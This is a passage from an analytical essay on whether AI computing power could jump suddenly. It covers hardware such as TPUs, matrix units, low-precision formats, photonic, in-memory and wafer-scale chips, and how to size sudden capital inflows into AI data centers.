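The switch could happen quickly because the hardware was already on sale. A similar gain today would require another large stock of hardware that AI developers had overlooked. This seems less likely than in 2010 because they now buy so much of the best hardware themselves.

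### Google's TPU

Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) only for neural networks, so it left out circuits that a GPU needs for other tasks. The first version used 8-bit integers and could run trained models (inference) but not train them. Google claimed it was up to 30 times as fast as a GPU for inference, according to a press report quoted by AI Impacts, but Nvidia disputed the comparison.

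Google did not achieve a gain close to this factor when it made a TPU for training. According to Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v2 of May 2017 did 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, about twice the speed of Nvidia's P100 from the year before but less than half that of the V100, which came out the following month. Later versions up to the v6e of 2024 were at best about as fast as Nvidia's fastest chip of the time.

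Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, and 2.5 times as much as one spent on the GB300. But Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If the margin on AI chips is similar, they cost Nvidia about a quarter of what customers pay, which is more than enough to explain the TPU's advantage over the GB300. A company large enough to design its own chips can thus get a jump in computing power per dollar without any breakthrough in technology.

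The benefit has spread slowly because, for most of the TPU's history, Google either used the chips itself or rented them out. Google and its manufacturing partner, Broadcom, began selling them directly only recently. In the third quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e received about 6% of the spending in Epoch's data and supplied about 15% of the computing power sold. This raised the average noticeably but did not make it jump. TPUs also did not visibly change the trend in Google's training compute. Google trained Gemini Ultra on them, and Epoch found that model consistent with the company's earlier trend.

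### Matrix units

An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 added matrix units called Tensor Cores. Each could multiply two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third matrix in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions (Del Sozzo et al.). The gain comes from specialization, since a circuit that does only this operation can use less of the chip for handling instructions and moving data.

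The table below uses Epoch AI's peak speeds and dates for Nvidia's main data-center chips. The last column shows how far each chip was ahead of a trend that starts from the previous chip and grows 36% a year.

| Chip | Release | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Gain over previous chip | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 2.1 × 10^13 | – | – |
| V100 | June 2017 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 5.7× | 4.5 |
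| A100 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2.6× | 0.2 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2.2 × 10^15 | 2.2× | 1.1 |
| B300 | August 2025 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1.1× | −1.0 |

The V100 is the only chip that stands out from the trend. Without its matrix units, its speed would have been 3.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, almost exactly on trend, so those units account for nearly all of its lead. The B200 is also ahead of the trend, but partly because it is dated to March 2024, when Nvidia announced it. Epoch's sales data show no Blackwell chips until the end of that year.

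The step in price-performance was smaller. AI Impacts estimated that GPUs with Tensor Cores did about half an order of magnitude (roughly three times) more 16-bit multiply-adds per dollar than those without. This equals 3.5 years of progress at 1.39 times a year, or 5 years at AI Impacts' own slower rate for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. It was a jump by either measure, but well short of the ten-year threshold.

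AI Impacts suggested that some of the recent progress in 16-bit arithmetic might be "catching up", as designers gave more of each chip to the operations AI needs. Later chips support this view. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips, which scientific computing needs and AI does not, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. Designers can reallocate space only until other uses have little left.

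At first, actual workloads sped up less than the chips' specifications suggested. AI Impacts quotes a 2020 post by Grigory Sapunov, who knew of nobody who had come close to the V100's peak of 120 trillion operations per second on a real task. To reach that speed, software had to arrange its work as matrix multiplications, and data had to arrive fast enough to keep the chip busy. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every 4 years, while their computing speed doubled every 2.3 years.

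Nvidia's competitors took several years to add matrix units, with AMD doing so in 2020 and Intel in 2022. AMD's best data-center GPU had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's best was 12% faster than Nvidia's.

Matrix units did not visibly speed up the growth of frontier training compute. If anything, growth seems to have slowed around 2018, a year after they arrived. Developers may have used the better chips partly to save money, or the effect may be too small to see, since a threefold gain is less than a year of growth when training compute is rising four- or fivefold a year.

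### Smaller number formats

Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, so a designer can fit more multipliers into the same area. Each number also takes up half the memory and half the bandwidth. Before 2016, Nvidia's GPUs could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software. The P100 added hardware for it and did 2.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, against 1.1 × 10^13 with 32-bit numbers. Later chips added hardware for 8-bit numbers, and the matrix units of the Blackwell generation (2024) added 6-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

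Epoch AI found that AI chips' peak speed is, on average, about 8 times their ordinary 32-bit speed with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. These gains come from both using fewer bits and adding matrix units. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic is about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Ordinary 32-bit speed doubles every 2.3 years, so a 30-fold gain equals about 11 years of progress. The gain built up over four chip generations between 2016 and 2022, but it would have been a discontinuity in speed if it had arrived in a single chip.

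Use of smaller number formats lagged behind the hardware that supported them. According to a 2020 source cited by Epoch, 32-bit numbers were still the most widely used format for both training and inference four years after the P100's release. Too little precision makes a model less accurate, and training is more sensitive to this than inference. Epoch describes a cycle in which researchers get a modest benefit from trying a smaller format, chipmakers then build hardware for it, and the larger benefit follows.

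Because of this cycle, smaller number formats have raised training compute gradually, by a factor of about 1.2 a year, with no visible jump. They make even less difference to Epoch's price-performance figure for chips sold, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits shows no improvement by that measure.

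Formats can make a series of chips look far better than it is. A well-known example is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, the 2024 version compares the P100's 19 trillion operations per second with the B200's 20,000 trillion, a gain of about 1,000 times in eight years, or 2.4 times a year. Much of this comes from changes that Nvidia cannot repeat indefinitely:

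- The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's for 4-bit numbers, which is worth a factor of about 4. From 4 bits, only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit.
- The B200's figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero.
- The B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon in place of one, for another factor of about 2.
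- Matrix units made the V100 about 4 times as fast as it would have been without them.

Together these factors multiply to 64, which leaves a factor of about 16 over eight years, or 1.4 times a year. The breakdown is rough, and matrix units have improved since the V100, but it suggests that the underlying trend was not extraordinary. The comparison also ignores price, and the B200 costs much more than the P100 did.

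### Rack-scale systems

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so chips have to exchange data constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer, went from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. Nvidia's own connection, NVLink, provides 900 gigabytes per second to each H100, and servers of that generation connected eight GPUs at this full speed. Rack-scale systems connect the GPUs in a whole cabinet. Nvidia's GB200 version links 72 so that software can treat them almost as one large processor.

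Better connections between chips don't raise the chips' peak speed. At the usual utilization of 30–50%, even perfect connections could make large training runs only two to three times as fast. Inference may gain more, because a chip that produces text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and a rack can spread the reading across many chips' memories.

So far, price-performance has stayed near its trend. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on the GB300 in the spring of 2025 bought 2.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the H100 in early 2023. The trend of 1.39 times a year would have given 2.1 times, so the GB300 was about one year ahead of it. Epoch's prices leave out the rest of the rack, and its speeds are theoretical peaks, so the data don't reflect the extra cost of the connections or any improvement in utilization. Frontier training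 compute has kept growing at about its previous rate.

### How fast a new generation spreads

A better chip raises the supply of compute only as buyers move to it. Buyers of Nvidia's AI chips moved almost entirely to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, within a year. Blackwell's share of spending on Nvidia's AI chips, calculated from Epoch AI's sales estimates, was 25% in the last quarter of 2024, then 60%, 77%, 91% and 99% in the four quarters of 2025.

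In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Blackwell's successor, Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, or about 19%, according to Tom's Hardware. It was Rubin's first quarter of production shipments, and Nvidia calls this the fastest product ramp in its history. Blackwell brought in less than $8 billion in its first quarter, according to Epoch's data, but Rubin does not seem to be gaining share of sales any faster. The two chips' shares are not strictly comparable, since data-center revenue includes networking equipment and other products, but nothing suggests that a new generation can now replace the previous one in a single quarter.

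If all buyers of AI chips moved to a new chip at Blackwell's pace, and manufacturers could make enough of it, even a sudden tenfold improvement in price-performance would look like a year of very steep growth in computing power. The average dollar spent on AI chips would buy 3.3 times as much computing power as before in the first quarter, 6.4 times in the second and 9.2 times in the fourth. If sales of computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5 times a year, then after one quarter the total sold to date would be about 1.5 times what it would have been without the new chip, and after a year 4.7 times.

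The seller may also keep part of the gain. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honor existing orders and plans to revise its prices in its next fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. It has not disclosed how large the changes will be or which products they will affect. If Rubin's price rises, a dollar could buy less computing power just as the new generation makes up most of Nvidia's sales.

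## How to judge a claimed hardware breakthrough

Researchers and startups regularly announce chips that are 10, 100 or even 1,000 times better than a GPU. Nvidia's matrix units gave only about three times as much arithmetic per dollar, so a claim like this would be far outside recent experience if it applied to the cost of training or running large models. It usually applies to something narrower, and seven questions help to find out what:

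1. Is the speed a projection, a theoretical peak or a measurement on a real task? GPUs in large training runs reach only 30–50% of their peak, so comparing one chip's peak with another's delivered speed can mislead by a factor of two or three.
2. Which number format does each chip use? Going from 16 bits to 4 is worth a factor of about four by itself.
3. Can the chip train models, or only run them? OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025. Moving all of that to new chips would at most have doubled the compute left for research and training.
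4. Do memory and networking keep up? Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data-center GPUs took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double, more than twice as long as their 16-bit speed. To write one token for one user, a chip normally has to read all of the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, and an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000. Serving many users at once narrows the gap, but for a single user, ten times faster arithmetic would change nothing.
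5. What share of the total cost does the invention affect?
6. Can existing factories make the chip, and how much of their capacity would it get?
7. Does existing software run on it? Developers have built on Nvidia's CUDA for nearly two decades, and they will be slow to adopt a chip that makes them rewrite their code or adapt their models.

### A thousandfold claim

In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) described an analog system, which computes with continuous quantities such as electric currents instead of ones and zeros. They estimated that their approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of the best digital processors. The South China Morning Post reported that the device could reach this speed "with future improvements". The headline of Live Science's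 *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* called it 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia GPUs, without that qualification.

The largest problem the team solved in hardware was inverting a 16 × 16 matrix. The analog circuit gives a rough answer in about 120 billionths of a second, and about ten rounds of correction bring it to 24-bit precision. The speed comparison uses projections for larger matrices and compares them with a single core of an H100. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the projected advantage based on measured response times is about tenfold. A thousandfold advantage also requires larger arrays and faster circuits than the team had built.

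An H100 has almost 17,000 of these cores, so 1,000 times the speed of one is about 6% of the speed of the whole chip. But a full-sized analog chip might hold many such circuits, so this comparison isn't quite fair either. The energy estimate doesn't depend on the number of cores, and it shows the analog system to be 3 to 5 times more efficient at 128 × 128 and nearly 100 times more efficient in the best case.

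However, the benchmark uses 32-bit precision, and an H100 is about 15 times as fast when it uses its 16-bit matrix units. The benchmark also measures matrix inversion, whereas AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. The team tested the system on detecting radio signals in mobile networks, and it may well be useful there, but the result provides little evidence about the cost of training AI.

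### How much of the cost a better chip affects

If chips are half the cost of a data center, free chips would only double the compute per dollar, because each chip would still need the same building, power supply and cooling. More generally, if chips make up a share s of the cost and become k times cheaper for the same performance, then:

**gain in compute per dollar = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

If chips account for half of total cost (s = 0.5), cutting their price by a factor of 10 multiplies compute per dollar by 1.8, and a factor of 100 multiplies it by 1.98.

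Servers' actual share of the cost is a little higher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. Free servers would therefore multiply compute per dollar by 2.5, and servers at a tenth of the current price would multiply it by 2.2.

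Many inventions affect only part of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chips' components, advanced packaging (joining the processor and memory into one unit) 15%, and the processor dies 13%. A process that made those dies for nothing would cut component costs by 13%. It would cut the cost of a data center by a smaller percentage, since buyers also pay for the chip designer's profit and everything else in the data center. Bernstein analysts quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* put the foundries' share of spending on a data center with Nvidia's GB200 at 2.5–3%.

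The limit on gains from cheaper chips does not apply in the same way to faster ones. If a new chip did ten times the work of an old one at the same price, and used the same power and space, each building would hold ten times as much compute, and compute per dollar would rise about tenfold. A claim of "ten times better" is therefore incomplete without the chip's price and power consumption.

Energy savings have a similar limit. Epoch AI assumes that an AI data center needs 2.5 times as much power as its chips alone, so the chips use 40% of the total. Chips that used no power would let the same power supply support about 1.7 times as much computing, or somewhat more because there would be less heat to remove.

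### How many wafers a better design gets

Factories make chips on discs of silicon called wafers. A new design adds to the world's compute only in proportion to the wafers it gets, and if the number of wafers for AI is fixed, it takes them from existing chips. If the design yields k times as much compute per wafer and gets a share w of the wafers, then:

**total output relative to before = (1 − w) + k × w**

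A design with ten times the compute per wafer multiplies total computing output by 1.45 if it gets 5% of the wafers, and by 5.5 if it gets 50%. Sales of computing power have been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the first gain equals about five months of normal growth and the second nearly two years.

A 5% share is realistic for a newcomer. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia alone to use 77% of the wafers for AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*. But an established rival can expand quickly. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* relays an estimate that AMD's share of demand for the leading kind of advanced packaging will rise from about 9% in 2026 to 20% in 2027, although this includes some ordinary server processors. With those shares, a design ten times better than the rest would multiply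 total output by 1.8 in the first year and 2.8 in the second.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory placed beside the processor) may be scarcer than wafers. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processor dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and personal computers. A design that needs neither advanced packaging nor high-bandwidth memory could take wafers from those products and add to the supply of AI chips without displacing any. If it used half as many wafers as AI chips did in 2025, it would raise total AI computing power sold by 50% with no improvement per wafer, or to six times the 2025 level with a tenfold improvement.

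The following invented example puts the questions together. A startup announces a chip 100 times as fast as an H100.

- It has compared its own 4-bit peak with the H100's 16-bit peak. At equal precision the ratio is about 25.
- On a real model the chip reaches 20% of its peak, against 40% for the H100, which leaves 12.5.
- It costs 2.5 times as much and uses 2.5 times as much silicon, so the gain is fivefold per dollar of hardware and per wafer.
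- It draws five times as much power, so each watt does 2.5 times as much work. If servers are 60% of the cost and everything else scales with power, compute per dollar rises 3.6 times.
- It gets 10% of the wafers, and the world's output of computing power rises 1.4 times.

A buyer who can get the chip has a large advantage, but the world's total AI computing power rises only as much as it normally would in four or five months.

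### Photonic chips

A photonic chip encodes numbers in light, for instance in its brightness. Each beam passes through tunable elements that let through a set fraction of it, which multiplies the number by a stored weight. Detectors add up the beams that reach them, so the chip can multiply a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one pass. For an N × N matrix, it does N² multiplications but converts only about 2N numbers between electronics and light. This helps explain why *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) claims that optical processors' energy advantage grows with model size.

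Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes the most impressive demonstration so far, a processor with six chips, 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. The processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. It ran standard neural networks at close to 32-bit accuracy without retraining them, but the networks were small by current standards. One was BERT-tiny, a version of the language model BERT.

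*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) compared this processor with Hermes, an IBM chip that computes inside its memory. The table adds figures for Nvidia's chips, calculated from their peak speeds and rated power.

| Chip | Precision | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | 16-bit, with shared exponents | 0.81 |
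| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 16-bit | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 2.8 |
| IBM Hermes | 8-bit inputs, roughly 4-bit weights | 9.76 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4-bit | about 9 |

Lightmatter's processor is about as efficient as a GPU from 2020 and about a fifteenth as fast as an H100. But a table in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists its efficiency as 65.5 trillion operations per second per watt. This is 80 times too high, because 65.5 trillion operations per second is the processor's total speed, not its speed per watt.

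The choice of baseline can be just as misleading. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) claims that its photonic network uses 220 to 330 times less energy per operation than Nvidia's best GPUs. But the network's reported 36.5 trillionths of a joule for each multiplication and addition is about 25 times what an H100 needs at peak speed. The baseline may be a GPU running a network so small that the GPU is mostly idle.

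Many of the obstacles to optical computing are physical. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) notes that the wavelength of light makes optical components orders of magnitude larger than transistors, and that noise typically limits precision to 4–8 bits. Larger matrices also need more light or more wavelengths. In one common design, each input has its own wavelength, and 100 inputs at 10 billion samples a second would need a range of 10 terahertz, while the usual optical band covers only 4. In another design, the light reaching each output falls with the square of the matrix size, to a ten-thousandth for a 100 × 100 matrix. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that some designs could exceed 10 trillion operations per second per watt, but this assumes components that are still immature.

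Even a perfect optical core would be limited by how quickly data reaches it. In the full-system simulations in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), moving data to and from memory often takes more energy than the computation. Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, is also difficult for many photonic chips because it multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with every input, and these chips hold one set fixed. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a design that can do both kinds of multiplication and has run small models.

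The German company Q.ANT is closer to a product. In November 2026 it showed a language model that used a photonic chip for part of its attention mechanism and an AMD GPU for the rest. The announcement gave no speed or energy figures, according to *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026). ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ* reports that commercial systems should follow in the second half of 2027 and will work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

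Light is more likely to help soon by carrying data between electronic chips. Lightmatter itself now concentrates on this, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the money and engineering in photonics is going the same way. The claim reported in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) also concerns a system of this kind. *Przyspieszyli kluczową technologie ponad sto razy* (Łysoń, 2026) explains that electronic chips still do all the computing in this system and light only connects them. A faster network can be very valuable, but its benefit for large training runs is limited to two to three times, the same as for rack-scale systems.

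### Computing in or near memory

An in-memory chip avoids much of the usual data movement by storing each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and computing there. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet. Near-memory designs keep ordinary digital circuits but attach them directly to the memory.

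Hermes shows that in-memory computing works at the scale of a whole chip, with about 12 times the energy efficiency of Lightmatter's processor. It holds about 4.2 million weights in 64 cores, each storing a 256 × 256 matrix. Its efficiency advantage over GPUs has largely disappeared as GPUs have moved to smaller number formats, and the B200 is about as efficient with 4-bit numbers. The B200's figure is a theoretical peak, so Hermes may still do better on some real tasks.

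Analog hardware must convert its results back to digital before the next step, and *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes an "ADC wall", where the analog-to-digital converters use more energy and area than the computation. Analog cells also vary and drift, so a model needs some adaptation to keep its accuracy. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) offers a way to adapt a model without retraining all of it. The language models tested on such hardware have mostly had 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

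Training on analog hardware is harder than inference because the weights change constantly and small errors accumulate. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) calls broadly applicable analog training an open problem, although a hybrid that uses digital circuits for the sensitive updates may help. Most developers of in-memory chips are therefore aiming at inference.

### Three-dimensional stacking

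When chips are stacked, data travels fractions of a millimeter instead of centimeters, and there is room for many more connections between the chips. Manufacturers already mass-produce stacked chips. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips, and AMD sells AI chips with processor dies on top of other dies.

*3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) combines stacking with in-memory computing by bonding a chip to layers of flash memory. It fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimeter, more than all of Hermes holds. A model with a trillion parameters would still need about 208,000 square millimeters, or the area of three wafers. Flash also wears out after repeated writing, so it is unsuitable for storing weights during training.

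Heat is the main obstacle to stacking processors on processors. An H100 produces up to 700 watts of heat from about 8 square centimeters, and a second layer would double the heat per unit of area while making the lower layer harder to cool. Stacking also doesn't reduce the number of wafers needed, since each layer needs its own silicon, and it increases the demand for advanced packaging. Its main benefit is likely to be faster memory, which matters a great deal for inference but less for large training runs.

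### Wafer-scale chips

Chipmakers normally cut a wafer into dozens of chips and then spend a lot of money and power reconnecting them. Cerebras, an American company, leaves the wafer whole. Data moves over short wires on the silicon, and spare cores take over from defective ones, so a single flaw doesn't ruin the wafer.

The gain is largest in inference for individual users. A Cerebras announcement listed in the *'AI hardware' directory* reports 969 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Eight H100s storing the model in 8-bit numbers could read all its parameters only about 66 times a second, which limits a single user to about 66 tokens a second unless the software guesses several tokens ahead. But the GPUs can serve many users at once, so the roughly 15-fold difference is in response speed, not cost per token.

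Cerebras sells these systems. The main obstacle is memory, since each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter, the model above takes up 810 gigabytes, so its parameters alone fill 19 wafers. Keeping the wafer whole also doesn't add transistors, so there is no reason to expect a large gain in peak compute per wafer. But the design uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor the packaging that joins it to a processor, so production could expand while both are scarce.

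### Chips for one model architecture

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A chip that runs only transformers can leave out the circuits that make a GPU flexible and use the space for more arithmetic.

In 2024 the startup Etched claimed that eight of its planned Sohu chips would produce 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and replace 160 H100s, so each Sohu would replace 20 H100s. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 9 × 10^15 per chip. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Faster arithmetic therefore has to provide only a factor of 4.4, and the rest comes from assuming that the H100s run at about a fifth of their peak. Better GPU software could close some of the gap between the H100s' actual and peak speeds. The B200's 8-bit peak is about half of what each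 Sohu would need.

This approach needs no new physics, and ordinary factories can make the chips. The obstacle is that developers keep changing their models. Designing a chip and recovering its cost takes years, and a new kind of attention or a successor to the transformer could make the chip useless. Google's TPUs, which are somewhat more flexible, have never been much faster than Nvidia's best chips.

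### Superconducting and reversible logic

Superconducting circuits use Josephson junctions, thin barriers between superconductors that switch very fast with very little energy. The circuits usually work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 watts at room temperature to remove one watt of heat at 4.2 kelvin, and real ones need several hundred. The circuits must therefore be hundreds of times as efficient as transistors just to match their energy use once cooling is included.

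Around 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit superconducting processor with more than 20,000 junctions. They estimated that its type of logic could use about 80 times less energy than ordinary chips, even counting refrigeration. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors, junctions are much larger than transistors, and there is no dense superconducting memory to go with them, so this technology is still a long way from competing with GPUs.

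Reversible logic reduces a different source of energy waste. Ordinary circuits discard information at almost every step, and erasing a bit always dissipates a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it can avoid that loss and recover most of the energy it puts into its signals. To do so, it has to switch gradually, and it needs extra circuitry. Such a chip would help where power is scarce, but it would be slower, so the same amount of computing would need more silicon. So far, only small test chips exist.

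Quantum computers need far fewer steps than ordinary computers only for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, for which someone has found an algorithm that exploits quantum states. Nobody has found an algorithm with a comparable advantage for training large neural networks on ordinary data. Training one this way would require loading trillions of tokens of text into the quantum computer, and measuring its final state yields only a small amount of information. Present quantum computers also make too many errors for long calculations.

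### The case for a surprise

Today's chips are far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, or 240 million times as much. If one operation has to erase a few thousand bits, the gap is still about 100,000-fold. The limit for the kind of transistor used today is much closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips with such transistors could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the best ones at the time.

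AI may also speed up chip design. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange the components of several generations of TPUs, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than conventional tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to simplify a TPU's arithmetic circuits. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of software enough to cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. These are small gains, but current models are much more capable than those behind AlphaEvolve.

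AI might help new chips more by writing software for them than by designing their circuits. If AI systems can translate and tune programs for an unfamiliar chip, developers have less reason to stay with Nvidia, and a good design could win buyers faster than the TPU did. Cheaper design would also make it worthwhile to build chips for a single architecture or even a single model. Companies would still have to manufacture and test the chips.

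### The case against

Development of new kinds of hardware is slow and usually public. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* (2024) puts the company's valuation at $4.4 billion, and its photonic processor appeared in *Nature* in 2025, but the hardware the company has since brought to production connects chips. GPUs also keep improving while a rival technology is being developed. If their price-performance grows 1.39 times a year, a claimed tenfold advantage shrinks to less than fourfold over a three-year delay.

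Existing software and shared factories slow the adoption of even a successful breakthrough. A chip based on new physics is likely to need new production lines and programming tools, and its developers would have to show results on large models before anyone ordered millions of them, so a forecaster should have several years of warning. An electronic design that ordinary factories can make and existing software can run would give much less warning, especially if it needed no high-bandwidth memory. Its gains would probably be smaller, because it would use the same transistors as other chips.

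## How to size a sudden inflow of capital

Money has contributed about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and companies can sign a financing deal much faster than anyone can develop a better chip. A sudden inflow of capital is therefore probably a likelier cause of a jump in computing power than a hardware advance. Headline sums are a poor guide to the size of an inflow because they often include uncommitted money, and several companies may announce the same dollars.

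### Where the money comes from

Most of the money for AI data centers is operating cash, which is what a company's business brings in after running costs but before equipment purchases. Amazon reported that its operating cash grew 33% to $161.4 billion in the year to June 2026, which is fast for such a large company but isn't a jump. A company can much more abruptly raise the share of its cash that it spends on equipment, for instance by ending share buybacks, but most of the biggest spenders have little room left to do so. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their combined operating cash. Of the five, only Microsoft had enough operating cash to pay for all its purchases.

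Bonds can fill a funding gap quickly, since a company with good credit can sell billions of dollars' worth in a day. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $28.7 billion from bonds in the third quarter of 2026, equal to more than half of its $51.4 billion capex, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market) usually takes longer because the parties negotiate terms for each project. In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and three other financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure from outside investors. The firms had not yet signed definitive agreements, and the money is to arrive "over time".

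Share sales can be just as quick. Alphabet raised another $12.4 billion in the same quarter by gradually selling new shares at the market price. Private companies instead sell stakes to a few large investors. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia alone has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. But share prices tend to fall when investors think a company is spending too much, which is also when it most needs their money. Alphabet's shares fell about 10% after it reported its third-quarter spending.

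Sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, control trillions of dollars. A few officials can commit a large amount, but most of the money is already in other assets that a fund would have to sell first. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. In October 2025, a group that included MGX and BlackRock also agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The price of an existing company goes mainly to its previous owners, so most of the money in a deal like this does not pay for new compute.

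A supplier's guarantee can appear fastest, because the supplier pays nothing at first. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with OpenAI's leases on a campus in Ohio owned by SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, Nvidia covers the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever SB Energy can recover by finding another tenant or selling the site, and OpenAI must then reimburse Nvidia (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*).

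The $105 billion is therefore the most that Nvidia could lose rather than money available to spend. SB Energy still has to raise the money for construction. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that the financing was undecided when the companies announced the deal, though people familiar with it said it would include equity, project loans and possibly bonds. The guarantee makes raising the money easier because lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. It takes effect in phases as the buildings become ready, and Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's finance chief as expecting the first phase in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028.

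### How to count it

Four steps turn a headline sum into an amount of money for AI hardware in a given year:

1. Separate the money that companies have announced from what they have contracted to spend, and both from what they have actually spent.
2. Count each dollar once, at the point where someone buys the equipment.
3. Take out land, buildings and spending unrelated to AI.
4. Spread the rest over the years in which companies will spend it.

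Compare the result with what the trend already predicted for those years.

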